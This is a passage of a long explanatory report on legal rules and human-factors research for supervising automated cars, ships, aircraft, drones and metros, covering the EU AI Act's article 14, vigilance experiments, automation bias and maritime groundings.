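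Manufacturers may rely on remote staff in the meantime. Suppose a police officer signals to an empty car to turn round because of a burst water main. Under guidance that Britain proposed (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), the system needs a strategy for detecting and responding to such instructions, but the manufacturer may use remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. If someone in a control centre has to interpret the officer's gestures, the safety case depends partly on how soon that person answers and how well they can see. The same document reports that the guidance cannot impose new obligations and that the forum may adopt it in March 2027.

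### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany gave a person outside the vehicle a legal role in 2021, when it added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act. These sections allow vehicles to operate without a driver in officially approved areas. Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. Under section 1e, the vehicle must be able to drive in its area without the supervisor constantly monitoring it.

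Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and could pass only by crossing a solid white line. Because continuing would break a traffic rule, the shuttle stops in a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. Under section 1f, the supervisor assesses the proposal and may authorise the manoeuvre, but the shuttle still does the driving. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the shuttle must refuse it and stay in its safe state.

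The supervisor therefore does not have to be on the loop during ordinary driving, but is in the loop in the strict sense for an exceptional manoeuvre, because the shuttle waits for approval. The law also allows the machine to reject a dangerous manoeuvre, but not an order to deactivate. The MASS Code has no equivalent provision.

The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when its signals show that this is necessary, respond to reports of technical faults, and contact the passengers at once if the vehicle has stopped in a safe state. The vehicle must signal early enough that a decision is needed, but the law again gives no figure. The vehicle's keeper, who may be a company, must make sure that someone performs these tasks. Other sections of the law cover data storage, trials and a later review of the law itself.

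As with all remote assistance, the shuttle does not request help with a lorry it has failed to detect. Section 1e addresses that risk through technical requirements for the vehicle rather than by requiring the supervisor to watch for mistakes.

Germany treats remote driving separately. *Automated Driving Roles* explains that, under a trial scheme running from December 2025 to November 2030, a person who steers a car remotely counts as its driver and must meet requirements on licensing, fitness, workplace and communications.

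### Britain, California and the people who go to the car

Under section 1 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A car that is safe only because someone is ready to take the controls is therefore not self-driving under the Act. A ship with an attentive officer on the loop would not meet the definition either.

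Some authorised cars will have a user-in-charge, a person inside who can take over. *Fallback user* (2023), from BSI, the national standards body, uses this term for the fallback user on British roads. A journey with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the Act gives this operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, while a separate authorised company is responsible for how the car drives. The operator could detect problems by having staff watch screens or by having software raise alarms, and the Act leaves the choice to licensing rules that are not yet fully in force.

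California distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving, or takes over when the automation cannot continue, while a remote assistant only gives guidance. Under the final rules of 2026, manufacturers must train assistants, make sure they are qualified and keep records. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the state dropped a proposal to require an individual permit for each assistant. Remote drivers must meet qualification and training requirements and be available to the police.

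A remote supervisor cannot move a crashed car or comfort its passengers, so Japanese law provides for an on-site response operator, who goes to the scene of an accident when the chief supervisor is monitoring from elsewhere. An uncrewed ship could rarely meet this requirement. Help can reach a stranded car in a city in minutes, but the engineers who restarted the Viking Sky could do so because they were already aboard.

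*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, also includes a remote intervention operator. According to the glossary's summary, this person may ask for or confirm certain manoeuvres but does not drive. The rules limit each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, first for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

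For these parking systems, an operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation and name the people responsible. The approval tests include overriding the system from outside the car and from inside it. In the outside test, someone performs the override and the car then leaves its safe state. This shows that the override works, but not that anyone would notice in time that it was needed.

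### Two pilots, even in the cruise

Aviation law has been much stricter about keeping people aboard. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special permission. European and American rules require at least two pilots on airliners.

In an aircraft with two pilots, one flies or manages the autopilot while the other monitors the flight and the first pilot's actions. Supervision is therefore a formal job with its own training and standard calls, and the supervising pilot can see what the autopilot and the other pilot are doing. Few remote operators have a colleague whose job is to check them.

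Manufacturers have proposed flying with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and published the results in 2025.

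The researchers asked whether the new arrangements could be as safe as present-day flying with two pilots. They considered what could go wrong when a pilot was alone, and what might reduce each risk. The pilot might fall ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice, or make a mistake with no second person to catch it. A visit to the toilet would leave the controls unattended. The resting pilot could come back to help, but people who have just woken think slowly for a while, which is a serious problem if the crew must decide something within a minute or two.

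The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls in the cruise was as safe as two. The case for one pilot throughout the flight was weaker still. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, and they could not meet it, though this does not prove that such flights would be dangerous. IMO's committee did roughly the opposite in May 2026, when it let flag States accept shore watches first and collect the evidence afterwards.

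The comparison with shipping is limited because there is much less time to wake someone on an airliner that loses cabin pressure than on the ore carrier with an empty bridge in mid-ocean, where there may be 20 minutes.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require someone to be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight with vision "unaided by any device other than corrective lenses", so watching through a camera is not enough. This requirement is stricter than the lookout duty in COLREG, and an operator needs a waiver to fly a drone beyond unaided sight.

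In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. They would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) that fly no higher than 400 feet, for work such as delivering parcels and inspecting power lines. The FAA took comments until October 2025, then reopened comments in January 2026 on how drones should detect other aircraft and give way to them.

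Under the proposal, software would fly these drones, with nobody controlling them by hand. A flight coordinator would oversee the flight and could intervene through simple commands, such as to land or return to base. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the company's flights as a whole. Neither would need a pilot's licence, and the company would bear the main responsibility.

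A coordinator would still be on the loop, but with less power than a ship's remote operator, who should be able to take over navigation itself. The limit has a safety rationale, since someone who has not been flying the drone and sees it only as a symbol on a map may do more harm than good with a joystick. Under the earlier formula, fewer kinds of intervention should mean fewer harmful ones. The drawback is that the coordinator can do little if the drone needs to do something other than land, wait or return home.

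The proposal also relies largely on equipment to avoid other aircraft. Pilots of crewed aircraft must keep watch to "see and avoid" others. A drone would instead detect other aircraft electronically, which is easiest when they broadcast their position. An old crop-dusting aircraft without a transmitter would be harder to detect, as a small wooden boat is for a ship.

### Trains with nobody in the cab

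Railways use four main grades of automation, and each grade specifies which staff are aboard. In grade 2, the train runs automatically between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track and can stop it. A grade 3 train has no driver, but an attendant travels with the passengers. A grade 4 train needs no staff aboard. Lille opened a metro of this kind in 1983. Paris has run line 14 this way since 1998 and later converted line 1, which had used drivers for more than a century.

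A metro driver's main safety task is to spot people or obstacles on the track and brake. Engineers have replaced that task in two ways. Many lines have walls along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them, so nobody can get onto the track. Nuremberg's automatic lines have open platforms, and sensors stop the trains if someone falls onto the rails.

Signalling keeps trains apart by letting each one move only as far as the track ahead is clear. If a train loses contact with the system or a door opens, it brakes or stays at the platform. Stopping in a tunnel can frighten passengers, but other trains cannot run into the stopped train while the signalling works. Staff in a control room answer alarms, talk to the passengers and send someone to the train. They do not have to watch each train as it moves, because preventing collisions does not depend on their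 attention.

Main-line railways are harder to protect because of level crossings, animals and thousands of kilometres of fence. The EU's technical specifications for automatic operation on its main lines go up to grade 2, with a driver in the cab. But in 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto began to run iron-ore trains without drivers on its own railway, through nearly empty land in Western Australia, after approval from the national rail safety regulator. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise the trains, which are some 2.4 kilometres long. They could hardly stop one in time to avoid a car on a level crossing, so cameras and warning equipment at the crossings matter more than the distance to Perth.

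### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets out a general rule on human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The design must include suitable displays and controls. Because the duty concerns design, a provider cannot meet it just by telling customers to pay attention.

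Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards. This covers both proper use and misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Oversight is therefore meant to be a second layer of protection rather than a substitute for a sound system.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. A supplier of navigation software, for example, might build in a stop control and specify how many people should be on duty.

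Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
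- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Paragraph 8.7.1 of the MASS Code includes most of these abilities but does not mention automation bias. Its inclusion here is an advance on paper, although knowing about the bias may not stop anyone from showing it. The words "safe state" are more useful, because they mean the designer must work out what a system does after it stops. Stopping the engines of a ship off a rocky coast, for example, would not put it in a safe state.

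Paragraph 5 applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. No other part of the article puts a human in the loop in the strict sense or specifies a number of people.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, while article 14 does not itself require anyone to oversee. Neither article requires evidence that these people catch mistakes. Green wanted agencies to produce such evidence before relying on human overseers.

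### Why article 14 mostly stops short of transport

An AI system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU safety laws cover. Annex I lists those laws in two sections. Section A includes laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, and article 14 applies directly to high-risk AI systems in those products. Section B includes the laws on motor vehicles, railway interoperability, marine equipment and civil aviation. The civil aviation entry concerns drones and the equipment for controlling them remotely.

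Article 2(2) exempts section B products from most of the Act, including article 14. The main provisions that still apply are the classification rule and articles 102 to 109, which amend the transport laws. These amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in these sectors. A carmaker's duties therefore come from vehicle approval law, and it faces a requirement like article 14 only if the Commission has added one to that law.

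The drafters had a good reason for this, because vehicles, aircraft and trains already went through detailed approval and a second set of requirements could have contradicted the first. For example, a rule that every car must have a stop button within a person's reach would fit poorly with a regulation for empty cars. But "take into account" is a weak instruction, since the Commission could consider human oversight and still require very little of it. Work has begun at least in aviation, where in November 2025 EASA proposed a first set of standards for trustworthy AI that draw on the Act.

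The boundary produces some odd results. Annex III of the Act separately lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so article 14 can apply to the software that controls traffic lights but not to a driverless car. Metros seem to fall outside both sections, because the railway directive in section B does not cover them. Section B covers a ship's autonomous navigation system only if it counts as marine equipment under EU law, and the marine equipment directive deals with equipment that international conventions require.

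The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has entered into force, according to a news headline published alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The proposal was mainly meant to give companies more time. High-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council both backed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Such a delay affects traffic lights but makes little difference to cars, because article 14 was not going to apply to them directly.

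### Why the answers differ

| Vehicle and rules | Who the human is | What that person must be able to do | May it run unwatched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance, UN | The driver | Supervise the system and the road, and drive | No |
| Automated car of type ADSF-1, UN | A fallback user in the car | Take over on request | Yes, until it calls |
| Driverless car, Germany | A technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate the car, contact passengers | Yes, in an approved area |
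| Driverless car, Britain | A licensed operator and its staff | Detect and respond to problems | Yes, once licensing is in force |
| Driverless car, California | A remote assistant or remote driver | Guide the car, or drive it | Yes, with a permit |
| Airliner, EU and US | Two pilots aboard | Fly, monitor and check each other | No |
| Drone out of sight, US proposal | A flight coordinator | Oversee the flight and give simple commands | No, a coordinator oversees it |
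| Unattended metro | Control-room staff | Answer alarms and send help | Yes, on a protected track |
| Ship under the MASS Code | The master and remote operators | Supervise, intervene and override | Not for navigation, because COLREG requires a lookout |

Much of the variation comes from how soon a vehicle can reach a safe stop. A car braking firmly from 50 km/h stops in about three seconds and 20 metres. A metro train at 80 km/h needs more than 20 seconds and about 250 metres, but the signalling has already cleared that stretch of track. Under IMO's manoeuvring standards, a ship 200 metres long may take up to three kilometres to stop with its engines full astern, and wind and current can then carry it onto rocks. An airliner cannot stop until it has landed. The longer a vehicle must keep operating after something goes wrong, the stronger the case for having someone there who can deal with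 problems its designers did not foresee.

The speed of events also affects how much a remote watcher can help. A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a child who runs into the road 20 metres ahead in under a second and a half. Even with a perfect data link, someone in a control centre could not see the child, understand the danger and brake in that time. Lawmakers who don't require constant remote watching of road vehicles therefore give up little protection against sudden hazards. A ship and a ferry on a collision course may have nine minutes, in which an attentive person ashore can do a great deal.

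A vehicle's surroundings matter as much as its speed. A metro company can wall off its track and decide what enters it, so unexpected events are rare. Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, though they can't prevent storms or a passenger's heart attack. Roads are open to everyone, so regulators limit where driverless cars may go, as Germany does with its approved areas. The sea is open too, but few flag States could close a stretch of it to small craft. A ferry that shuttles across one marked channel resembles a metro more than an ore carrier does, so a regulator could reasonably require less of the person watching it.

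Lawmakers also differ on whom they hold responsible. Britain makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that in Texas the automated system is legally the operator, but traffic citations generally go to the vehicle's owner. Part 108 would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the drone company. When an organisation is responsible, the law can let it decide who supervises and when. Airline captains and ships' masters, however, are personally responsible. The IMO kept the role of master in the MASS Code, so it also had to ensure that the master could still intervene.

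## Can a person watching from shore notice, understand and act?

If a ship is due to meet a ferry in nine minutes, a remote operator has time to prevent a collision, but only by noticing the danger, understanding it and acting effectively. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people do each of these less well when a machine normally does the work. Hardly any of those experiments took place in shore centres, and maritime researchers have mostly studied small groups over short watches.

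### Asleep in the Trondheim Fjord

Early on 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten was heading for Orkanger in the Trondheim Fjord with 16 people aboard and one officer on the bridge. It missed a change of course and continued straight at about 16 knots. It ran ashore at Byneset at 5.06 a.m. and stopped a few metres from a house, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026). Schuler (2025) reported in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch.

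Ships carry an alarm meant to prevent this, and IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out how it should perform. According to Cult of Sea, a website for seafarers, the alarm must run whenever a ship is under way. If the officer does not reset it within a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, a light comes on, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge. If there is still no response, the system alerts other people elsewhere on the ship. The draft standard in IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026) lets the officer reset the timer with a single action.

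Norwegian inspectors confirmed that nobody had switched on the bridge alarm on the NCL Salten before it ran aground, and found that the ship's safety management system did not meet requirements (The Maritime Executive, *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*, 2025). The master had taken the key to the alarm when going off watch at midnight, so the second officer could not have activated it. A Norwegian court gave the master a suspended sentence of 30 days (Levold, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*, 2026). It found the master inattentive but not deliberately careless. The master reported being distracted by a problem with the cargo and the ship's depth in the water (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*). The second officer denies negligence and was still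 awaiting trial in August 2026.

A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority thought the accident might never have happened if the alarm had been on. The master's lawyer argued that it could have happened anyway because of the ship's speed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. Either could be right, depending on when the officer fell asleep. At 16 knots, a ship covers about six kilometres between the last reset and the first sound if the alarm interval is 12 minutes, and about 1.6 kilometres if it is three. An officer who dozed off half an hour before the turn would probably have woken in time, but one who dozed off two minutes before it might not have.

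Noise alone does not always wake people. MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine accident investigators, reports that the master came onto the bridge at 6.50 a.m. and found alarms ringing and the chief officer asleep. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. On this ship too, the watch alarm was off. If it had been on, it would have alerted someone else when the chief officer did not respond.

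A shore centre can use the same kind of watch alarm as a ship, and colleagues in the room may notice if someone nods off. The NCL Salten case also supports automation, because a navigation system following a route does not fall asleep and would presumably have made the turn. But the person ashore is there for when the system itself gets a turn wrong, and staying awake is not enough to ensure that they notice the error.

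### Why a quiet screen is hard to watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long air patrols missed echoes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and described the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, servicemen watched a blank clock face whose pointer jumped once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far, and the men had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

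Some of that decline may be caution. People who see few signals come to expect few, and want more evidence before they press the key. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) examined earlier experiments and found that people's ability to tell a signal from the background also drops, by an amount that depends on the task. The distinction matters at sea because an operator who has only grown more cautious will miss more problems but also make fewer unneeded interventions, which partly compensates. An operator who has become less able to recognise a problem will miss more without that benefit. Watching a quiet screen is also taxing, as a review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) concludes in its title, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

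It is hard to say how far these results apply to a shore centre. Mackworth's volunteers had 24 signals to find every hour. If a navigation system makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, its supervisor has only that one to find, and no laboratory can run a session long enough to measure how many such errors a person would miss. In other ways the operator's job is easier. A radar picture of a busy strait is more interesting than a blank dial, and a ferry that the system has mistaken for a moored barge stays on the screen for minutes, while the double jumps that Mackworth's volunteers watched for were over in a second.

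### Alerts, shorter watches and something to do

Alerting people when something happens, instead of asking them to watch screens, works for dangers that the automation detects. It may make people worse at noticing the dangers it misses, because people who get used to alerts check less for themselves.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated this automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated flying task, and some also had a computer aid that announced most events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges, although both groups could see the same readings. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, most students followed the aid. The participants were not mariners, but a master's certificate offers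 no obvious protection against a habit that usually saves effort and works.

An owner could take some alerts from a source separate from the navigation software. For example, a simple radar alarm could sound for any object that comes within a mile, however the software has classified it. The alarm would sound for the ferry labelled "moored barge", but also for every real moored barge, so it would suit open water much better than a harbour.

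Shorter watches have better experimental support. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour at the dial with half an hour's rest, their performance stayed near its early level. Following this pattern strictly over an eight-hour shift would require 15 handovers, and at each one the incoming operator would have to build up the picture of the traffic that the outgoing operator already had. Two operators could instead sit side by side and take turns watching the same ship, so that each already has some picture of the traffic when taking over, but the owner would have to be willing to pay for both.

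Short watches do little for someone who has not slept. gCaptain's *Supertanker Ceres I detained in Malaysia* describes an officer who joined the Hafnia Nile after an overnight journey and took the watch at midnight, having had less than two hours' uninterrupted rest in 38.5 hours. The ship's accident with the supertanker Ceres I killed one crew member. The pattern of watches also affects sleep. In Project Horizon, a European simulator study that reported in 2012, 90 ships' officers worked realistic watches for a week, and those working six hours on and six off slept less than those working four on and eight off. Remote operators have the advantage of sleeping at home between shifts, but some must still work overnight.

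A different approach is to give the watcher something to do. In 2020 the skipper of the Norwegian fishing vessel Stian-Andre fell asleep on the way into port, and the vessel hit a fish farm and later sank at the quay. An automatic system was steering along a set route and required no action from the skipper. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority concluded in its *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre* (2021) that steering by hand when approaching port would help prevent the skipper from falling asleep.

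That is an investigator's judgement about one accident, but an experiment supports it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people supervise an automated task in a flight simulation and had some of them do it manually for ten minutes partway through. Those people were better at spotting failures after the automation took over again. A remote operator could similarly steer for a short stretch in open water.

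Any task meant to keep the operator alert has to concern the ship. Paperwork keeps an operator awake but draws attention away from the traffic, and pressing a button every six minutes soon becomes a reflex. It would be more useful for the operator to write down every half-hour which vessel the ship will have to give way to next, and then compare the answer with the system's prediction.

### Awake, responsive and wrong

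Porathe reports that between five and nine on the morning of the blackout, the Viking Sky's diesel generators gave 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. The alarms then stopped until 1.37 in the afternoon, about 20 minutes before the ship lost power. NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) has since confirmed Porathe's explanation that low oil and rough seas together caused the blackout.

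Acknowledging an alarm takes only a press of a button, so it doesn't show that anyone understood the alarm. All 18 alarms in those four hours were acknowledged, which would look excellent by any measure of responsiveness. To understand them, someone had to connect a brief dip in the oil with the storm ahead and conclude that several generators might stop at once. Porathe presumes that the engine crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown.

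Being on board does not guarantee that a person will notice a hazard, and neither does being responsive. In July 2026 the cargo ship Misje Verde ran down a small motorboat north of Gothenburg, killing a mother and daughter (Eriksson, 2026, *Kaptenen och lotsen döms efter olyckan på Tjörn*). According to the summary of the judgment in *Pilot and master both convicted*, the court found that the pilot had taken over the steering and navigation, and with them the responsibility for keeping a lookout. The person responsible for the lookout was therefore on board and, because they were steering, would have passed any test of wakefulness.

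People can also watch their instruments attentively and still be misled. In 2023 the ferry Marco Polo drifted off course and ran aground off Sweden because the captain and an officer relied on a faulty satellite position. Researchers at a British university reproduced this kind of error in a simulator with 75 final-year navigation cadets and a smaller group of serving navigators. In teams of five or six, they navigated a large simulated container ship past Land's End through banks of fog. During a ten-minute watch, the researchers moved the ship's displayed position 300 metres further east every two minutes, as an attacker sending false satellite signals might.

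The cadets and the moderately experienced navigators took eight minutes on average to notice the error, by which time the position was about 1.2 kilometres out. The most experienced mariners noticed it almost at once. Laying the radar picture over the electronic chart would have exposed the error immediately, because the two coastlines would not have matched. Some participants became suspicious but did not know how to check.

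Seventy-five cadets in such teams make only about 14 crews, so the experiment was small. It also took place on a simulated bridge, where several people were watching the screens and had good reason to expect trouble. A lone operator ashore, three hours into an uneventful shift, would probably take longer than eight minutes. The most useful result for owners is the gap between cadets and experienced mariners, because it suggests that the skill lies in knowing which information to compare, and people can learn that.

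### Why good automation leaves people less prepared

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this skill is likely to fade. The paper is an argument about industrial plants and aircraft and reports no experiment. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must then handle the hardest cases without the practice that routine work used to provide. Designers also ask the operator to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the operator could. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

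Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Students made route decisions in a simulated car journey with different amounts of computer help, from none to full automation, and then the computer failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions afterwards. Their answers to questions during the task showed that they were slower because they had understood less of what the information on the screen meant, though they had perceived it about as well as the others.

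The size of the effect varies, and a single experiment with students could be a chance result. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while everything worked but worsened it when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose what to do. A system that only marks the ferry as a crossing vessel would therefore carry less of this risk than one that also selects the turn.

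That may be a reason to leave the choice of turn to the operator, but the same analysis found that routine performance improves with more automation, and a ship spends nearly all its time in routine conditions. Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how bad the failures are. Laboratory experiments cannot show this, because the experimenters decide how often the machine breaks down.

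### What stays behind on the ship

The European research project MUNIN, which worked on uncrewed cargo ships from 2012 to 2015, built and tested a prototype shore centre. In *From Desk to Field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) described trials in which a handful of people with seafaring experience dealt with simulated incidents. They concluded that moving the tools and routines of a bridge ashore did not by itself give operators the awareness they would have had aboard. Trials this small can reveal problems but can't show how common they would be.

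Operators on shore lack, among other things, what mariners call "ship sense". Without looking at anything, an officer aboard feels the deck lean as the ship turns, hears the engine labour, and feels through the feet when the hull starts to slam into the waves. A shore centre can display the angle of roll as a number and play the sound of the engine room through a loudspeaker, but the operator has to attend to the number and will probably turn the loudspeaker down. An officer who glances up from the chart to the window also sees the whole horizon at once, whereas an operator sees only the directions the cameras cover and has to choose between them.

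Some knowledge of the sea has never come from instruments. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe describes a great-grandfather who captained a coastal steamer in Sweden in the 1930s. In a westerly storm, he would pass only 40 or 50 metres off the cliffs at Islandsberg because the incoming and reflected waves cancelled each other out. A remote operator who had never sailed that coast would see a ship heading for the rocks and very likely intervene.

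Supervising a ship from shore also has advantages. The operator is warm, dry and not seasick. Thermal cameras can show a person in the water at night whom nobody on a bridge would see, and the operator can zoom in or replay the last minute. A colleague can take over the radio while the operator deals with the traffic, and an engineer may be in the next room. On the NCL Salten, the second officer was alone on the bridge. Comparing a bare shore desk with a well-run bridge, or a well-equipped shore centre with a tired officer alone at five in the morning, does not support a general conclusion.

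### Showing what the ship intends to do

If operators lose track of the situation while the automation works, a display could help them catch up. Porathe has sketched a "quickly getting into the loop" display, which would open automatically when an alarm sounds. It would show the type of problem, the weather and visibility, the system's assessment of the situation, what the system is about to do and how many seconds remain until then. The operator could let it continue, choose an alternative with a click, or take manual control.

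In Porathe's example for a small passenger ferry, another vessel approaches from starboard. A solid green line shows the turn the system has chosen, with a certainty score of 98 beside it. Dashed green lines mark other manoeuvres that comply with COLREG, and yellow and red lines mark those that do not. An operator who had been busy with something else could grasp this display much faster than a radar picture, a chart and a list of alarms.

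Porathe described the display before anyone had tried it out on operators, because the pandemic limited the work to desk research without interviews or user tests. The argument for showing a system's intentions is strong, since an operator who can see only the ship's present course does not know that the system has failed to plan a turn until the turn is late. But a clear display can also make a wrong answer more convincing. If the system has mistaken the crossing ferry for a moored barge, it may show a solid green line straight ahead with a score of 98, because the score reflects the system's own confidence. It would be better to show the camera image and the object's measured speed beside the label "moored barge", since an operator who saw that the object was moving at 12 knots would have reason to doubt the label.

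Porathe recognises that the display, like any alert, never appears if the system has missed the problem. If the system diagnoses the wrong problem, the operator loses time on irrelevant information.

The same paper proposes a way to handle short breaks in the data link. A copy of the ship's decision software would run ashore, fed with the same data. If the camera and radar feeds cut out, the copy would keep simulating what the ship was probably doing, so the operator could follow along until the link returned. Porathe warns that the simulation would soon become obsolete, since it would not include, for example, a small boat that appeared after the break. The screen would need to show clearly that it was displaying a prediction, or even an attentive operator could mistake it for what was actually happening.

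### Seconds for a driver, minutes for an operator

Most research on taking over from automation concerns cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. Researchers generally stop timing when the driver first brakes or turns the wheel, which is before the driver is in proper control. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds before they were steering steadily again.

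Even the longer figure is of little use for ships. A driver sits in the car, facing the direction of travel, and can feel its speed. The danger is usually straight ahead, and braking is usually a reasonable first response. A remote operator may first have to find out which ship needs attention, and then where it is, what the traffic around it is doing, how deep the water is on either side and which of its systems still work. The operator must then predict several minutes ahead, because a ship that begins to turn now will not be on its new heading for some time. A quick response can be the wrong one, because an operator who takes control within 2.7 seconds and turns away from the ferry may be turning towards a shoal that was not on the screen.

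According to Porathe, whether the operator should have six seconds or six minutes depends on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop the operator has been. Porathe expects someone who has been dealing with another vessel to need minutes. This fits the rough values that Rødseth and colleagues proposed, but both are expert estimates. Measuring the time needed would require tests with trained operators on realistic shifts. The time available on a given ship has to be calculated separately.

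Porathe's design leaves split-second decisions to the automation and gives the operator those between one and ten minutes ahead. The automation should also never hand the ship to someone who is unprepared. The example behind this rule is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their screens. On a ship built to Porathe's rule, the system would always be carrying out its own plan, which the operator could overrule.

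The rule is a good one for cases where the operator responds late or not at all, because the system then takes a planned action instead of none. It would have been harder to follow on flight 447, the accident that inspired it, because the automation had lost the measurements it needed to make a plan. Porathe accepts that designers will never foresee every case. The rule suits ships better than it would have suited that flight, because at sea the system can often fall back on slowing down or holding position.

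### Keeping up the skill

An operator who understands the problem in time still has to handle the ship. Porathe doubts that someone who has long since lost the skill could take full manual control, and suggests simpler commands for most purposes. The operator could enter a heading and a speed, or drag the planned route to one side of a group of fishing boats, and the software would control the rudder and engines. A joystick would remain for emergencies. But the simpler commands depend on software that may have caused the problem, and in an emergency the operator would have to use a joystick they have hardly touched.

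Regular practice is the usual answer, and research on pilots suggests what people should practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. The pilots had lost little of their skill at handling the controls, but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If mariners are similar, an hour a month with the joystick would maintain their handling skills but not the thinking skills that are more likely to fade. A better exercise would be to remove the satellite position without warning, or put a false label on a ferry, and have the operator work out what was wrong.

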